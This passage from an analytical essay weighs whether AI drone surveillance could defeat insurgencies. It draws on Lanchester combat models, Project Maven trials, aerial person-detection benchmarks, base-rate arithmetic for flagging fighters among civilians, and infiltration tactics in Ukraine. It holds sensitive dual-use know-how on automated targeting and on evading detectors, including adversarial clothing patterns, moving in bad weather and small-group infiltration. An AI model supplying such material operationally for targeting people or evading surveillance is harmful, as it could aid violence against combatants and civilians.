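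Spreading out helps guerrillas if they are hidden but hurts them if they are visible. In Deitchman's equations, ten groups of 100 are as strong as one group of 1,000, even if the army fights them one at a time. If both sides can aim their fire, an army of 1,000 that meets those ten groups in turn would destroy them all and lose only 51 soldiers. The ten groups would need about 3,200 fighters in total to match it. MacKay therefore advises troops who have dispersed against unaimed fire to be ready to regroup quickly if the enemy learns to aim. But regrouping under constant observation is one of the most dangerous things a scattered force can do.

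These figures are illustrations rather than forecasts. MacKay reports that Lanchester's equations fit data from battles such as Kursk and the Ardennes rather poorly. At the RAND Corporation, Schaffer (1968) developed similar equations for small guerrilla engagements and judged them inadequate for predicting the outcome of an insurgency, but useful for checking whether casualty claims were credible.

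Deitchman's basic equations also leave out much of what decides such wars. In the equations, both sides keep the same tactics throughout, nobody joins or deserts, and the guerrillas have no sanctuary across a border. Deitchman treated tactics as a choice, however, and concluded that the regulars could win with the right weapons, countertactics and group sizes, but that it was extremely difficult to reduce the large numerical advantage they had needed in successful campaigns.

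The model also leaves out politics, because its fight ends only when one side has nobody left. The United States left Afghanistan after fewer than 2,500 military deaths in twenty years, a tiny fraction of its forces. Guerrillas can therefore win with far fewer fighters than the equations require, if they survive until the other side tires of the war. The model is more informative about holding ground openly, which takes something like the number of fighters the equations require.

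### When the army sees some of the fighters

Real surveillance will fall somewhere between blindness and perfect sight. In *Lanchester Models for Irregular Warfare*, Kress (2020) describes a way to represent this with a number μ (the Greek letter mu), which runs from 0 for no information about targets to 1 for complete information. A share μ of the army's attacks hits guerrillas it has located, and the rest land on people at random. If P is the number of people in the area, the guerrillas fall at a rate of

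rR × [μ + (1 − μ)G/P]

With the same army and the town of 5,000, the guerrillas need the following numbers to win.

| Share of attacks with good information (μ) | Guerrillas needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 |
| 1 per cent | 174 |
| 10 per cent | 379 |
| 50 per cent | 741 |
| 90 per cent | 955 |
| 100 per cent | 1,000 |

The first gains in information have the largest effect. Going from no information to 10 per cent nearly quadruples the number of guerrillas needed, while going from 90 to 100 per cent adds 5 per cent. An army can therefore make life much harder for guerrillas without anything like Amodei's all-seeing swarm. An army that already has good informants also gains less from adding drones than one that starts with no information.

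Kress finds information less valuable in a different version of the model. In that version, an army with μ at 0.1 can make up for its missing information by raising its kill rate by about 65 per cent, and one with μ at 0.5 needs a rise of less than 25 per cent. He concludes that a small rise in the kill rate helps more than an equal proportional rise in information. But this version has no civilians. At the start of the fight, the area the army fires into holds only guerrillas, so the army needs at most to double its kill rate to offset their concealment. If 1,000 guerrillas are hidden among 5,000 people, it needs to raise its kill rate tenfold. The more civilians there are for each fighter, the more an army should spend on sensors rather than firepower.

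Information also includes more than video. Kress cites a study that models intelligence work as a queue, in which reports arrive faster than analysts can read them. The study found that counterterrorism agencies should spend more on analysis relative to collection, contrary to their practice. AI makes analysis cheaper, so it could raise μ even if the number of drones stayed the same.

### Kress and Szechtman on civilian harm

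When Deitchman's soldiers miss the guerrillas, they hit nobody. In a town of 5,000 they would hit civilians, and some of the survivors might take up arms. Moshe Kress and Roberto Szechtman built this into a model in *Why Defeating Insurgencies Is Hard* (2009). The rate of civilian casualties, C, is

C = rR(1 − μ)(1 − G/P)

This is the number of attacks made without good information, multiplied by the chance that a random person is not a guerrilla. Casualties produce recruits at a rate θ(C), which rises with C and is zero when no civilians are hurt. The state also receives reinforcements, written here as s. In the notation used above, the two forces change as follows:

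dG/dt = θ(C) − rR[μ + (1 − μ)G/P]

dR/dt = s − gG

With better intelligence (a higher μ), the government now kills more guerrillas and also creates fewer new ones. According to Kress, perfect targeting would eradicate the insurgents "in no time", but under reasonable assumptions a government with imperfect information can never eradicate them and can at best contain them at a manageable size.

Containment arises, for example, if every ten civilian casualties produce one recruit and the army has no intelligence. The insurgency in the town then settles at about 455 fighters, whatever its initial size. Below that number, civilian casualties produce recruits faster than the army kills guerrillas, and above it the army kills guerrillas faster than recruits replace them. A larger army doesn't change the figure, because it kills more guerrillas and more civilians in the same proportion. At 455 fighters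 the army loses between four and five soldiers a day, so a government that cannot replace them will eventually lose.

As intelligence improves, the insurgency shrinks quickly, settling at about 215 fighters when μ is 5 per cent and about 59 when μ is 8 per cent. Above roughly 9 per cent it dies out. In this simple case the army can eradicate the insurgency with imperfect intelligence, so the "never" in Kress's summary must depend on further assumptions. One possibility is that intelligence gets worse as the insurgency shrinks, because twenty fighters leave fewer traces than 400 and fewer neighbours know who they are. If μ falls towards zero along with the group, the army goes back to hitting mostly civilians, and the insurgency recovers.

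That assumption matters a great deal for the claim about drones, because informants can report only on fighters they come across, while a fleet that watches everyone watches the last cell as closely as it watched the first 400 fighters. If its software could still recognise the last fighters, μ would stay high and the insurgency would end. But when fighters are very rare, even a low false positive rate means that most of the people the software flags are civilians, so the near-perfect intelligence needed for eradication is hardest to get at that stage.

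If a state raised μ to 99 per cent anyway, an army of 1,000 would hit one civilian every ten days and could remove almost ten guerrillas a day. Recruitment through civilian harm would practically stop. But people also join armed groups over land, religion, pay or hatred of the government, and Kress and Szechtman's equations do not include these recruits. The army could remove five of them a day as they joined, but it could not keep up with fifteen, however good its information. Even with perfect information, the outcome would depend on the Response premise, because the army would have to remove guerrillas faster than new ones joined.

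The shape of the recruitment curve is uncertain. Aghaieebeiklavasani and Rokni Lamouki (2025), in *The planar Lanchester model of insurgent warfare*, replace the steadily rising curve with ones that level off or eventually fall. They argue that extreme violence can cut insurgents off from the population, citing Guatemala and El Salvador. With these curves, the same war can have more than one stable outcome, depending on where it starts, and extra firepower can sometimes make the government lose. A falling curve would fit the "brute force" methods that Meserole mentions. Which curve is realistic depends on how civilian harm affects recruitment, which researchers have measured in several wars.

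Kress wrote in 2014 that Afghanistan and Syria had confirmed the result on containment. Afghanistan's government fell in 2021 and Syria's in 2024. This does not contradict the model, which allows for two kinds of stalemate. A stalemate with little government violence is so fragile that a small shift in the balance of forces can bring the government down, while one with a lot of violence is more stable. But the collapses show that containment is a poor predictor of how a war will end. Foreign support, which the equations omit or reduce to a fixed flow of reinforcements, strongly influenced when both governments fell.

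A sanctuary abroad would also weaken the result for perfect intelligence. The Taliban's leaders spent much of their war against the Americans in Pakistan, where the Afghan army could not go. If half of a group is always across a border, an army that sees everything on its own side still cannot eradicate the group unless it is willing to strike inside the neighbouring country.

### The hider-finder competition

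In all these equations the analyst chooses the value of μ, but in a war both sides try to change it. Calcara, Gilli and colleagues (2022) present a theory of that contest in *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War*. They argue that since the 1960s, better sensors and guided missiles have made being seen in air warfare so deadly that aircraft and air defences are locked in a "hider-finder" competition. Each has to find the other without being found, and each improvement in finding gives the other side a strong reason to hide better. The outcome then depends on the skill and equipment of both sides, not just on whether one of them has drones.

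In their account, the fighting around Tripoli in 2019 and 2020 went through several rounds of this. The UN-recognised government lost 22 of its 24 drones, many of them to Russian-made air defences that the United Arab Emirates had supplied to its rival, Khalifa Haftar. In November 2019 Turkey sent the government missiles and jammers, which blinded Haftar's radars and let the drones fly again. By May 2020 Haftar's crews had switched off their radars and were using optical sensors, and shot down several more drones. In Syria, Turkey located government soldiers partly through their phones, and abruptly lost its advantage when the soldiers switched to communicating on paper.

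The theory allows tactics to change, which the equations do not, but it is less clear that it gives a reason to expect balance. A losing side has a motive to find an answer, though one may not exist or the side may be unable to afford it. Calcara and colleagues make a similar point about electronic countermeasures, which work only if they are more advanced than the enemy's. They also found that drones widened existing gaps in power, as when Turkey used them against poorly equipped Kurdish groups. A rebel group usually has no air defences and no industry, so it starts far behind.

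Two other mechanisms could limit the gap between the two sides. The first is that each side can copy the other. The Washington think tank CNAS (2024) attributes the lack of a decisive drone advantage in Ukraine partly to how quickly each side adopts the other's innovations, many of which use commercial technology. Rebels can also buy commercial technology, but not a national surveillance network. The second mechanism is physical cover, since roofs and soil will still block a drone's view however good its software becomes.

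Without such mechanisms, the theory mainly describes how past competitions went. Calcara and colleagues expect future wars to resemble past ones unless new technology significantly alters or ends the competition. They note that some experts have warned of this, and Amodei's forecast amounts to the same warning.

The theory's scope is also narrow. Calcara and colleagues studied mainly MALE drones and left out the strategic level of war, so they do not try to explain why a government gives up or a population changes sides. *The drone revolution?*, a later article on the same debate, calls for theories with more "political specificity". Calcara and colleagues' cases do include sanctuary and outside help. In Libya, foreign powers supplied most of the decisive equipment on both sides, so a rebel group without a patron might have had no way to counter drones.

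Even if fighters eventually learn to hide from new surveillance, the delay can be fatal. Haftar's crews learned to counter the Turkish jammers too late to change the battle for Tripoli. In the earlier example, an army that could see 500 guerrillas needed 55 days to kill them all, so a countermeasure that took three months to develop would help only the people who replaced them.

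## Tests of automated recognition

In the models of guerrilla war, the analyst chooses how well the army can tell fighters from civilians. Trials of recognition software come closer to measuring this ability, but most test an easier task, such as spotting a tank in a satellite image or a lost hiker on a mountainside.

A detector marks the places in an image where it registers a person and gives each mark a confidence score. The operator ignores marks that score below a chosen threshold. Recall is the share of the people present whom the detector marks, and precision is the share of its marks that fall on people. If ten people are in view and the detector makes twelve marks, eight of them on people, recall is 80 per cent and precision is 67 per cent. Lowering the threshold usually brings in more marks on people, but also more false marks on objects such as rocks.

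Researchers compare detectors without fixing a threshold by plotting precision against recall at every threshold and measuring the area under the curve, called average precision. If the software looks for several kinds of object, they take the mean across all of them (mean average precision, or mAP). A detection usually counts as correct only if the area its box shares with the true box is at least half the area the two boxes cover together. The same error in position reduces this overlap more for small targets. For a person 8 pixels wide, a box that sits 3 pixels to one side has an overlap of 45 per cent and counts as a miss. For a person 80 pixels wide, the same error leaves an overlap of 93 per cent. A low mAP on drone images can therefore reflect slightly misplaced boxes as well as people the software never found.

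Accuracy, the share of all judgements that are right, is a nearly useless measure when the target is rare. *Do You See What I See?* (2022), a study of automated content analysis, gives the example of software that labels every item online "not extreme". It could be right 99.9 per cent of the time because terrorist propaganda is such a small part of online content.

### Project Maven

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 so that software could search the drone video its analysts had no time to watch. The first users, special operators in Somalia, found it useless and disconnected it, but later found some uses for it, according to Kraus (2026) in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson's book on the project. During one raid, an algorithm detected someone hiding in the bushes whom every human screener had missed. More than half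 of Maven's detections were still wrong at that time, but false detections are tolerable when an analyst can dismiss each one in a second and a missed person might have a gun.

The US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps has developed Maven since 2020 in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024) explains that soldiers and software developers use these exercises to practise the whole kill chain, first in simulations and finally with live rounds against practice targets. In the best-known comparison with human analysts, from 2024, soldiers correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time and Maven about 60 per cent, falling to 30 per cent in snow, according to Bloomberg figures in the Kyiv Independent's *NYT Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine's battlefields*. These look like hit rates, which don't measure how often the soldiers or Maven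 mistook something else for a tank.

Manson described similar drops in performance in a 2026 interview with The Wire China. Algorithms that had become good enough in the desert fell to 30 per cent accuracy or lower in the Philippines, where the background was green and the objects were different. In Ukraine, detection scores dropped to between 10 and 30 per cent. The software had trouble with snow and couldn't distinguish an intact tank from one with its turret blown off.

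The scores recovered after the Americans collected new satellite images of Russian tanks and had the algorithms retrained. Probasco also reports that soldiers noticed an algorithm performing worse as the weather changed, and that developers then improved it. The figure for snow therefore probably reflects the wrong training data rather than a permanent limit. An army that expects a war in a particular place can gather images beforehand. Breaking Defense (2025) reports that Ukrainian developers retrained free, open-source models on battle data, often from a single sector of the front.

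The 2024 figures are also old. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* says the system has improved dramatically since the exercises of 2023 and 2024, and reports that American forces used it to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran. *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, published by the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which has produced Maven's vision models, lists among the agency's achievements an accuracy that can "meet or exceed human detection, classification, and tracking performance". According to *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, the agency's director was already making that claim in May 2024, only months after Bloomberg's much less favorable comparison. The claim and the comparison could both be accurate if they involved different objects and images.

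Most of the newer public evidence concerns speed. The agency's director told a conference that the time from sensing a target to engaging it fell from hours to minutes in one recent exercise (Breaking Defense, 2025). Probasco found that a targeting cell of about 20 people using Maven could match one that had more than 2,000 staff during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The U.S. Army's *Scarlet Dragon links military, industry to test artificial intelligence for warfighters* describes a December 2025 exercise that tested drones, defences against drones and the rapid sharing of targeting data.

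These results support the Response premise more than the Recognition premise. Speed may even weaken recognition if it leaves people less time to catch mistakes. Kraus quotes an officer who used the words "Accept. Accept. Accept." to describe rapidly agreeing with the algorithm.

### People seen from drones

A tank is easier to recognise than a person because it is several metres long and looks like little else. *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints* (Venkat and Anjali, 2026) is the most careful recent test of recognising people. It covers detectors that might be small enough to run on a drone. Venkat and Anjali used 1,582 photographs from mountain search exercises, with 3,091 people at 15 locations. They trained each detector on photographs from some locations, set its threshold using another location, and tested it on locations not used in either step.

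At the new places YOLO11n, a standard small detector, found 45 per cent of the people. Venkat and Anjali had set its threshold to allow 0.5 false detections per photograph, but it made 0.87, and in an earlier run it made more than three times the number allowed. A larger model on the ground then rechecked the 16 most promising spots in each photograph, which raised the share of people found to 54 per cent, with 0.64 false detections per photograph.

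That combined system's precision works out at 62 per cent, but only because the photographs contain an average of about two people each. If people were a hundred times rarer and the software made just as many false detections, precision would be 1.6 per cent. Venkat and Anjali calculate that at two images a second and 0.64 false detections per image, each drone would produce about 77 false detections a minute. The 116,000 drones needed to view all of Myanmar every ten minutes would produce about nine million a minute, although many would be repeated detections of the same objects, such as rocks.

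Published scores can also be too high because of how researchers divide their data between training and testing. In the release that Venkat and Anjali used, 66 of the 103 official test photographs were exact copies of training photographs. On a separate set of thermal images, their own small detector found 33 per cent of people under the official division, but only 12 per cent when they held back whole recordings for testing. They treat this comparison as exploratory. The detector YOLO11n found 55 per cent on the stricter test.

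Another test used drone footage of a trail that was not in any of the software's training images. The best version of YOLO11n trained on the mountain photographs included a walker among its 16 most likely spots in 92 per cent of frames at 117 metres, but in 4 per cent at 9 metres. A version trained on ordinary photographs did well at 9 metres and badly at 117. The choice of training images can therefore matter as much as the choice of detector, and software that works at one height may need different settings or training at another.

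Simulated snow impaired recognition less than snow impaired Maven. *A Search and Detection Autonomous Drone System* (2022) added falling snowflakes to drone images. A deeper neural network's accuracy fell from 94 to 90 per cent, and a simpler one's fell from 73 to 58. The system found people from heights of up to 24 metres with snowflakes and 27 without, so even the better network had an easy view by military standards.

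Detection software has performed worse in real searches than on benchmarks. Venkat and Anjali report that Thomas Manzini and Robin Murphy ran a detector on 18,759 images from the hunt for a missing hiker. It had scored 79 per cent precision and 84 per cent recall on the mountain photographs. In the search it produced no useful lead, missed members of the search team and labelled bushes and rocks as people. Software that looks for unusual patches had a precision below 3.5 per cent on colour images from a police search over forest at about 300 metres.

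A state could do better than this by sending images to far larger models in a datacentre, comparing several frames before raising an alarm and buying better cameras. But larger models would still need training data from the right places, and the radio links would have to carry the images.

### Combining views through a forest canopy

Oliver Bimber's group at Johannes Kepler University in Linz, Austria, has developed airborne optical sectioning, a way to find people under trees. A drone takes many thermal images along its path, and a computer lines them up so that each point on the ground stays in the same place. Leaves, being above the ground, shift from one image to the next. If the drone flies at 35 metres, a leaf 15 metres up shifts by 75 cm across the aligned picture for every metre the drone moves. When the computer averages the images, the leaves blur and a warm body on the ground remains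 as a faint bright patch.

Schedl, Kurmi and Bimber (2020), in *Search and Rescue with Airborne Optical Sectioning*, found that combining the images before running the detector worked much better than running it on each image and combining the results. A single image may show only a few warm fragments, none of which looks like a person. With the combined images, they reached a precision of 96 per cent and a recall of 93 per cent.

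They followed this in 2021 with a drone that did the processing on board and adjusted its own route. In 17 field trials it found 38 of the 42 people hidden under the trees, and it raised one false alarm on routes planned in advance. Venkat and Anjali call this the strongest result they know of for people under canopy. Forest canopy therefore hides people less reliably than one would expect from the odds for a single line of sight.

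The method is slow, however. The drone flew about 35 metres up at one metre a second, and eight flights covered about 6 hectares. At that rate, one square kilometre would take about 133 flights, and the forested two-fifths of Myanmar would take about 36 million. The people also had to be warmer than the ground around them and stay still while the drone collected its images. Several drones photographing at the same moment could in principle remove the need to stay still. Even so, the method looks better suited to searching a patch of forest that the army already suspects than a whole country.

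*Multimodal Object Detection Under Sparse Forest-Canopy Occlusion* (2026) tested the same principle in a computer-generated forest. The simulation isolates the benefit of seeing the ground from many angles, but it cannot measure how often the method fails among real trees.

### Camouflage and adversarial patterns

Ordinary camouflage makes a person resemble the background, and Venkat and Anjali's field test gives some idea of how much appearance can matter. With the drone at 60 metres or higher, the best detector's 16 likeliest locations included a motionless person in earth-toned clothes in at most 7.5 per cent of frames. When the person wore a bright vest, the figure rose as high as 100 per cent at 90 metres, but only to 33 per cent at 117 metres. The test covered one site, and height, pose and tree cover changed along with the clothing, so it does not show how much difference the clothing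 made by itself.

Adversarial patterns exploit the way a particular neural network processes an image, though they can be conspicuous to a human observer. In *Fooling Automated Surveillance Cameras* (2019), Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé of KU Leuven in Belgium showed that a printed picture held in front of the body could hide its holder from a widely used person detector. In *Adversarial T-shirt!* (2020), Xu and colleagues put a pattern on a T-shirt and evaded the same detector in 57 per cent of physical tests and 74 per cent of digital tests.

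These experiments filmed people at close range with ordinary cameras. From a high drone, a person may be only a few pixels wide, too few to show a detailed pattern, and a thermal camera detects heat rather than printed colours. A state can also change or retrain its software without telling anyone, and the wearer has no safe way to find out whether the pattern still works. The experiments with adversarial patterns are strong evidence that detectors can fail in ways people would not, but they don't give much reason to think an armed group could rely on the patterns.

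### From a person to a fighter

All these tests measure whether a system can detect a person. A perfect detector over a city of a million people would mark all of them without showing which were fighters. Identifying fighters has been difficult to automate even in a war between uniformed armies. ISW's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* judged in June 2025 that drones in Ukraine generally still needed an operator for tasks such as identifying a target.

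The software has to identify guerrillas by indirect signs, such as a weapon, a visit to a known safe house or a pattern of phone calls. The US National Security Agency (NSA) tried this in Pakistan with its Skynet program. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* describes how Skynet reportedly used records from the country's mobile phone network to analyse people's travel and contacts, then scored everyone on how closely they resembled a courier for a terrorist group. Israel's target-generation software has since rated people in Gaza in a similar way.

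Such programs are harder to train and test than a tank detector. Anyone can check whether a photograph shows a tank, but a government often does not know for certain whether someone was a fighter, even after killing them. It may therefore be training and testing its software on its own mistaken labels. The fighters it does know about are the ones it caught, who may have been more careless than the rest.

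### One million people and 2,000 fighters

Suppose the software is nevertheless good, and it watches a million people, of whom 2,000 are fighters. It correctly flags 90 per cent of the fighters and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the civilians. It therefore flags 1,800 fighters and 9,980 civilians, so only 15 per cent of the people it flags are fighters. If it wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the civilians instead, the number of civilians flagged falls to 998, and 64 per cent of the people it flags are fighters.

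In general, if b is the base rate, h the share of fighters flagged and f the false positive rate, then

precision = bh ÷ [bh + (1 − b)f]

When fighters are rare, f affects precision far more than h does. Raising h from 90 to 100 per cent in the first example improves precision only from 15 to 17 per cent.

This arithmetic is a serious objection to automatic strikes but a weaker one to surveillance. Roughly one in seven people on the software's list is a fighter, compared with one in 500 in the whole population. If each of the 11,780 names takes ten minutes to check, a large agency could check them all in an eight-hour day with about 245 analysts. The state can then concentrate its best cameras and its informants on a small fraction of the population. Whether this leads to the right arrests depends on whether the analysts have evidence that the software did not.

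A government that attacked everyone on the list without checking would hit 5.5 civilians for every fighter. If every ten civilian casualties produce one recruit, as in the example based on Kress and Szechtman's model, the armed group would shrink at first, but the base rate would fall with it. With 200 fighters left, the same software would flag 180 of them and 9,998 civilians, or 56 civilians for each fighter, and the attacks would create more fighters than they removed. The group would settle at about 1,100 fighters. A false positive rate of 0.1 per cent would reduce that to about 110.

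The false positive rate also has to apply to the whole period of surveillance, not to each look. A fleet that sees everyone every ten minutes looks at each person 144 times a day. If each look had an independent 0.1 per cent chance of a false flag, the software would flag about 134,000 civilians at least once a day. It could avoid most of these false flags by waiting for suspicious signs on several looks, but that works only if it doesn't keep making the same mistake about the same person, as it may with a farmer who carries a long tool every morning.

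### Combining phones, faces and movement

A second source of information can greatly improve the list. The odds that a random person is a fighter are 2 to 998, or 1 to 499. A source that flags 90 per cent of fighters and 1 per cent of civilians multiplies the odds for anyone it flags by 90. A second source of the same quality multiplies them by 90 again if its errors are independent of the first source's. The odds are then 8,100 to 499, so 94 per cent of the people both sources flag are fighters.

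Errors are often not independent. Suppose half of the false positives come from 4,990 civilians, such as taxi drivers, doctors and traders, who resemble fighters in every source because they visit the same villages and call the same numbers. The other half are random. The table compares the results.

| Rule for flagging someone | Fighters | Civilians | Share who are fighters |
|---|---|---|---|
| One source | 1,800 | 9,980 | 15 per cent |
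| Two sources agree, independent errors | 1,620 | 100 | 94 per cent |
| Any two of three agree, independent errors | 1,944 | 297 | 87 per cent |
| Two sources agree, 4,990 lookalikes | 1,620 | 5,015 | 24 per cent |
| Three sources agree, 4,990 lookalikes | 1,458 | 4,990 | 23 per cent |

When some civilians resemble fighters, adding the third source makes the list slightly worse. It removes more fighters from the list but almost no more civilians, because the random errors are already gone.

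Phone and movement data are especially likely to share errors, since the phone often supplies both. If a man lends his phone to his cousin, the call records and the location records will both be attributed to the wrong person. Both kinds of data can also mislead when an innocent person behaves like a target. According to NSA slides that the news site The Intercept published in 2015, Skynet gave a very high score to Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. His contacts and journeys both resembled a courier's because he travelled to interview militants as a journalist.

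Face matching is a more independent source of evidence, because its errors usually come from a poor image or a chance resemblance and have little to do with where someone travels. But a match gives only a name, which identifies a fighter only if the state's population database already links that name to the armed group. If that link came from the same phone records, the match adds no new evidence of guilt. An intercepted order or a weapon found in a search would add some, because a taxi driver is unlikely to have either.

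The misses can also be correlated. If every source misses the same 200 fighters, perhaps because they stay indoors and own no phones, combining the sources will not find them. Two hundred people could not openly hold a city of a million, but they could keep carrying out attacks there for years.

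## Hiding under constant observation in Ukraine

Almost everyone who moves near the front line in Ukraine is a soldier, so drone crews seldom have to distinguish fighters from civilians. Their harder tasks are finding people who hide and hitting them before they reach cover. No two armies have ever watched each other so closely. Thousands of small attack drones, many costing a few hundred dollars, fly every day along 1,200 km of front, according to Reuters' *Drones dominate Ukraine battlefield four years into fighting* (2026). One Ukrainian soldier told Reuters that he had seen 54 drones attack a single target within an hour.

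### How the kill zone widened

In January 2025 the ground that both armies disputed was at most one or two kilometres wide, according to *The Strange Transformation of the Front Line in Ukraine* (Maurin, 2026), an account by a volunteer who fought near Pokrovsk. By that autumn it was usually about 15 km wide, and Ukrainian drones could systematically attack Russian forces in a belt about 30 km deep, according to *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine* (Watling, 2025), from the London institute RUSI. In May 2026 the kill zone reached 15 to 25 km from the front line, according to *Ukraine’s Intermediate-Range Strike Campaign and New Mechanized Attacks* (ISW, 2026). In October *Drones buzz overhead, troops hunker underground in Ukraine's hellish kill zone* (Myre, 2026) gave a width of 10 to 20 miles, or 16 to 32 km. Some of these figures measure the ground that neither army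 firmly holds and others the distance at which drones make movement dangerous, but both have clearly grown.

Drone surveillance affected vehicles first. ISW judges that neither army can mass infantry or heavy equipment within 30 km of the front. A Ukrainian tank commander told Reuters that he keeps his T-72 under netting and uses it as a fixed gun, because drones would swarm it in an open field. Both armies have moved their artillery and armour 20 to 50 km behind the line, according to Meduza's *Panic in the rear* (2026). They are not safe even there, since Ukrainian drones were hitting Russian trucks more than 100 km behind the front in May 2026.

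Few infantry remain in the forward positions. Rob Lee, an American analyst who often visits Ukrainian units, estimated on ChinaTalk's *WarTalk* that Ukraine averages five or six infantry soldiers per kilometre, perhaps fewer. At that density, some 6,000 to 7,000 people hold the whole front. They live in basements or in holes dug under trees, with the next position often 500 metres to a kilometre away. Heavy drones deliver nearly all their food, water and ammunition.

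Much of the harm from constant observation falls on wounded soldiers. Lee said that in many places they have to walk out or wait for a ground robot, whose trip can take 12 hours or more. The chief doctor of a hospital in Kharkiv told Reuters that evacuation now takes more than three days on average. One of the hospital's patients had worn a tourniquet for over two months.

### What the casualty figures measure

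Drones caused less than 10 per cent of casualties in 2022 and up to 80 per cent in 2025, according to Reuters, citing *Mapping the MilTech War*, a study by Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues (2026) for the French institute Ifri. The *Annual Report 2025* (2026) of the Constitution Protection Bureau, a Latvian intelligence service, attributes 70 to 80 per cent of the killed and wounded in both armies to drones, but does not give a method. Another Ifri study estimates that drones cause 60 to 70 per cent of all losses, including equipment. Some Ukrainian brigade commanders told Lee that drones caused 100 per cent of casualties in their units.

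There is little serious doubt that drones now cause most casualties, since officials and soldiers on the ground agree. The exact figure is uncertain because hospitals don't count soldiers who die in their positions, and a casualty from an artillery shell directed by a drone could be attributed to either weapon.

The share of losses caused by drones does not measure how well people can hide. Suppose an army of 10,000 loses ten soldiers in a month, including eight to drones, and another army of the same size loses 5,000, including 4,000 to drones. Drones cause 80 per cent of the losses in both armies, but soldiers in the second are 500 times as likely to be hit by a drone.

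How long people last in forward positions is more informative. Several brigades told Lee that their infantry spend at least three months there without relief. Many stay for six or nine months, and a few have stayed for more than a year. Lee could interview only those who came out, so their stories make survival look more likely than it is. Still, they show that a person can live for months within reach of thousands of drones.

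Maurin describes how cover and concealment can affect survival. His unit had to hold an 80-metre trench that lay open to the sky. The first eight men were out of action in less than a day, and the next four lasted less than ten minutes. A few hundred metres away, six riflemen in two covered holes in the undergrowth held out for ten days against the same assault. The comparison is imperfect because the Russians already knew where the trench was and were fighting for it. Maurin considers it a major liability in itself when the enemy already knows a position.

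Soldiers who hide also give up much of their ability to fight. Lee said that commanders often tell their infantry to let Russians walk past unless they come within 20 or 30 metres. A Russian drone is often watching, and opening fire would reveal the soldiers' position. They instead report what they see, and Ukrainian drones attack. This works for an army with plenty of drones, but a rebel who hides equally well and has no one to call for a drone strike may survive without being able to attack.

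### Small groups and bad weather

Armies now attack much as they defend, with a few people at a time. In mid-2025 Watling watched footage of Russian soldiers infiltrating, or slipping between Ukrainian positions to gather behind them, in groups of two to five. In January 2026 a spokesman for Ukraine's Third Army Corps described infiltration by single soldiers near Lyman (ArmyInform, *These are not even groups, but infiltration by individual occupiers*, 2026). ISW reported groups of one to three that spring. As a result, the front has no continuous line, and Russian and Ukrainian positions are intermixed.

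The groups are so small because each extra person makes detection more likely. If each person who crosses the zone has a 20 per cent chance of giving the whole group away, independently of the others, a group of n people crosses unnoticed with a probability of 0.8ⁿ. That is 51 per cent for three people and about 0.1 per cent for thirty. The risks are not really independent, since one tree may hide the whole group, but the chance of crossing unnoticed still falls quickly as a group grows.

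Soldiers also move in fog and rain, which blind cameras and ground small drones. Lee spoke to an infantryman who had walked 18 km to leave his position, a journey that can take days because soldiers wait for bad weather to move. Watling found that Russian units also wait for bad weather before sending groups forward on motorbikes and buggies. Infiltration is harder in winter because the trees lose their leaves, thermal cameras work better in the cold, and an infiltrator who cannot find a basement may freeze. Lee expected Russian advances to slow in winter for these reasons, and they did.

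Infiltration gained ground in 2025. Russian casualties fell slightly, from 430,000 in 2024 to 418,000, while Russia took about a third more territory, according to Euromaidan Press. Casualties per square kilometre therefore fell by roughly a quarter. Re: Russia estimates that Russia had about 100 soldiers killed or wounded for each square kilometre it took, and gained less than 1 per cent of Ukraine's territory in the year.

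Russian casualties per square kilometre captured rose eightfold in 2026. Russia captured only about 260 km² between February and July, Euromaidan Press (2026) reported. Lee cited a Ukrainian estimate of about 35,000 Russian casualties a month, or about 800 per square kilometre over those six months. Both years' casualty totals depend on Ukrainian counts and cover the entire front, including soldiers who were defending, but the rise would still be eightfold if Ukraine exaggerated by the same proportion in both years. The Kyiv Independent attributes the stall to Ukrainian drones and to an army that had learned to counter infiltration.

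### Operation Vivaldi

Ukraine's own offensive near Lyman went better. The Third Army Corps began Operation Vivaldi in May 2026 and made it public on 15 September. It reported that it had cleared 75 km² and liberated 10 km², and that it planned four phases, according to NV's *‘First season’ of four. What to know about the Vivaldi counteroffensive* (2026). *Inside Ukraine's secret counteroffensive in heavily fortified Donbas* (Terajima, 2026) reported that the corps had liberated 277 km² and 16 villages by 14 October.

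Before advancing, Ukrainian forces targeted the Russians who were watching them. Meduza's *Why neither Russia nor Ukraine can turn the tide of the war* (2026) describes how they spent the summer cutting off supplies to the drone operators and electronic warfare crews of the Russian army defending the sector. By mid-September, Ukrainian forces put Russian losses at about 1,500 people and more than 12,000 drones, according to h.ua's *Операція «Вівальді»* (2026). After this long preparation, Ukrainian troops quickly took a substantial area, advancing 10 to 15 km in all. They moved in small assault groups, mainly by infiltration.

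The Ukrainians took more than a month to capture the village of Shandryholove, which covers 0.17 km². Soldiers had to cross a minefield and then a river under constant Russian drone and artillery surveillance. Terajima reports that the first group of three barely made it across and that the next two groups set off mines and turned back. Those who got across kept moving, and their battalion commander said the enemy "couldn't figure out where we were". Other infantry slipped behind the Russian positions to block the way out.

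Open ground remained dangerous throughout the operation. A soldier who took part told Mukhina (2026), in *Ukraine's Vivaldi operation cleared 85 square kilometers near Lyman*, that well-placed Russian defenders could spot an assault group as it crossed and fight it at a distance. Infiltration was also not enough to keep the ground the Ukrainians had taken. According to Axe (2026), in *Armored assaults aren't dead*, robots cleared mines and blew up bunkers, but infantry had to ride in on armoured trucks to hold it.

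The operation was slow. It advanced 10 to 15 km in five months, an average of 65 to 100 metres a day, although it erased 18 months of Russian gains, as Axe (2026) points out in *Ukraine’s 3rd Army Corps took the lessons of the failed 2023 counteroffensive*. The casualties are much less clear. By late September Ukraine claimed about 3,000 Russian losses. *Ukrainian troops achieved historic 10-to-1 casualty ratio in Vivaldi push* (NV, 2026) quotes a radio interview in which Yevhen Dykyi, a Ukrainian veteran, said the attackers had lost ten times fewer people than the defenders. Together the two claims would imply only about 300 Ukrainian casualties. Both come from the winning side, and attackers rarely do so well against prepared positions, so the ratio deserves some suspicion.

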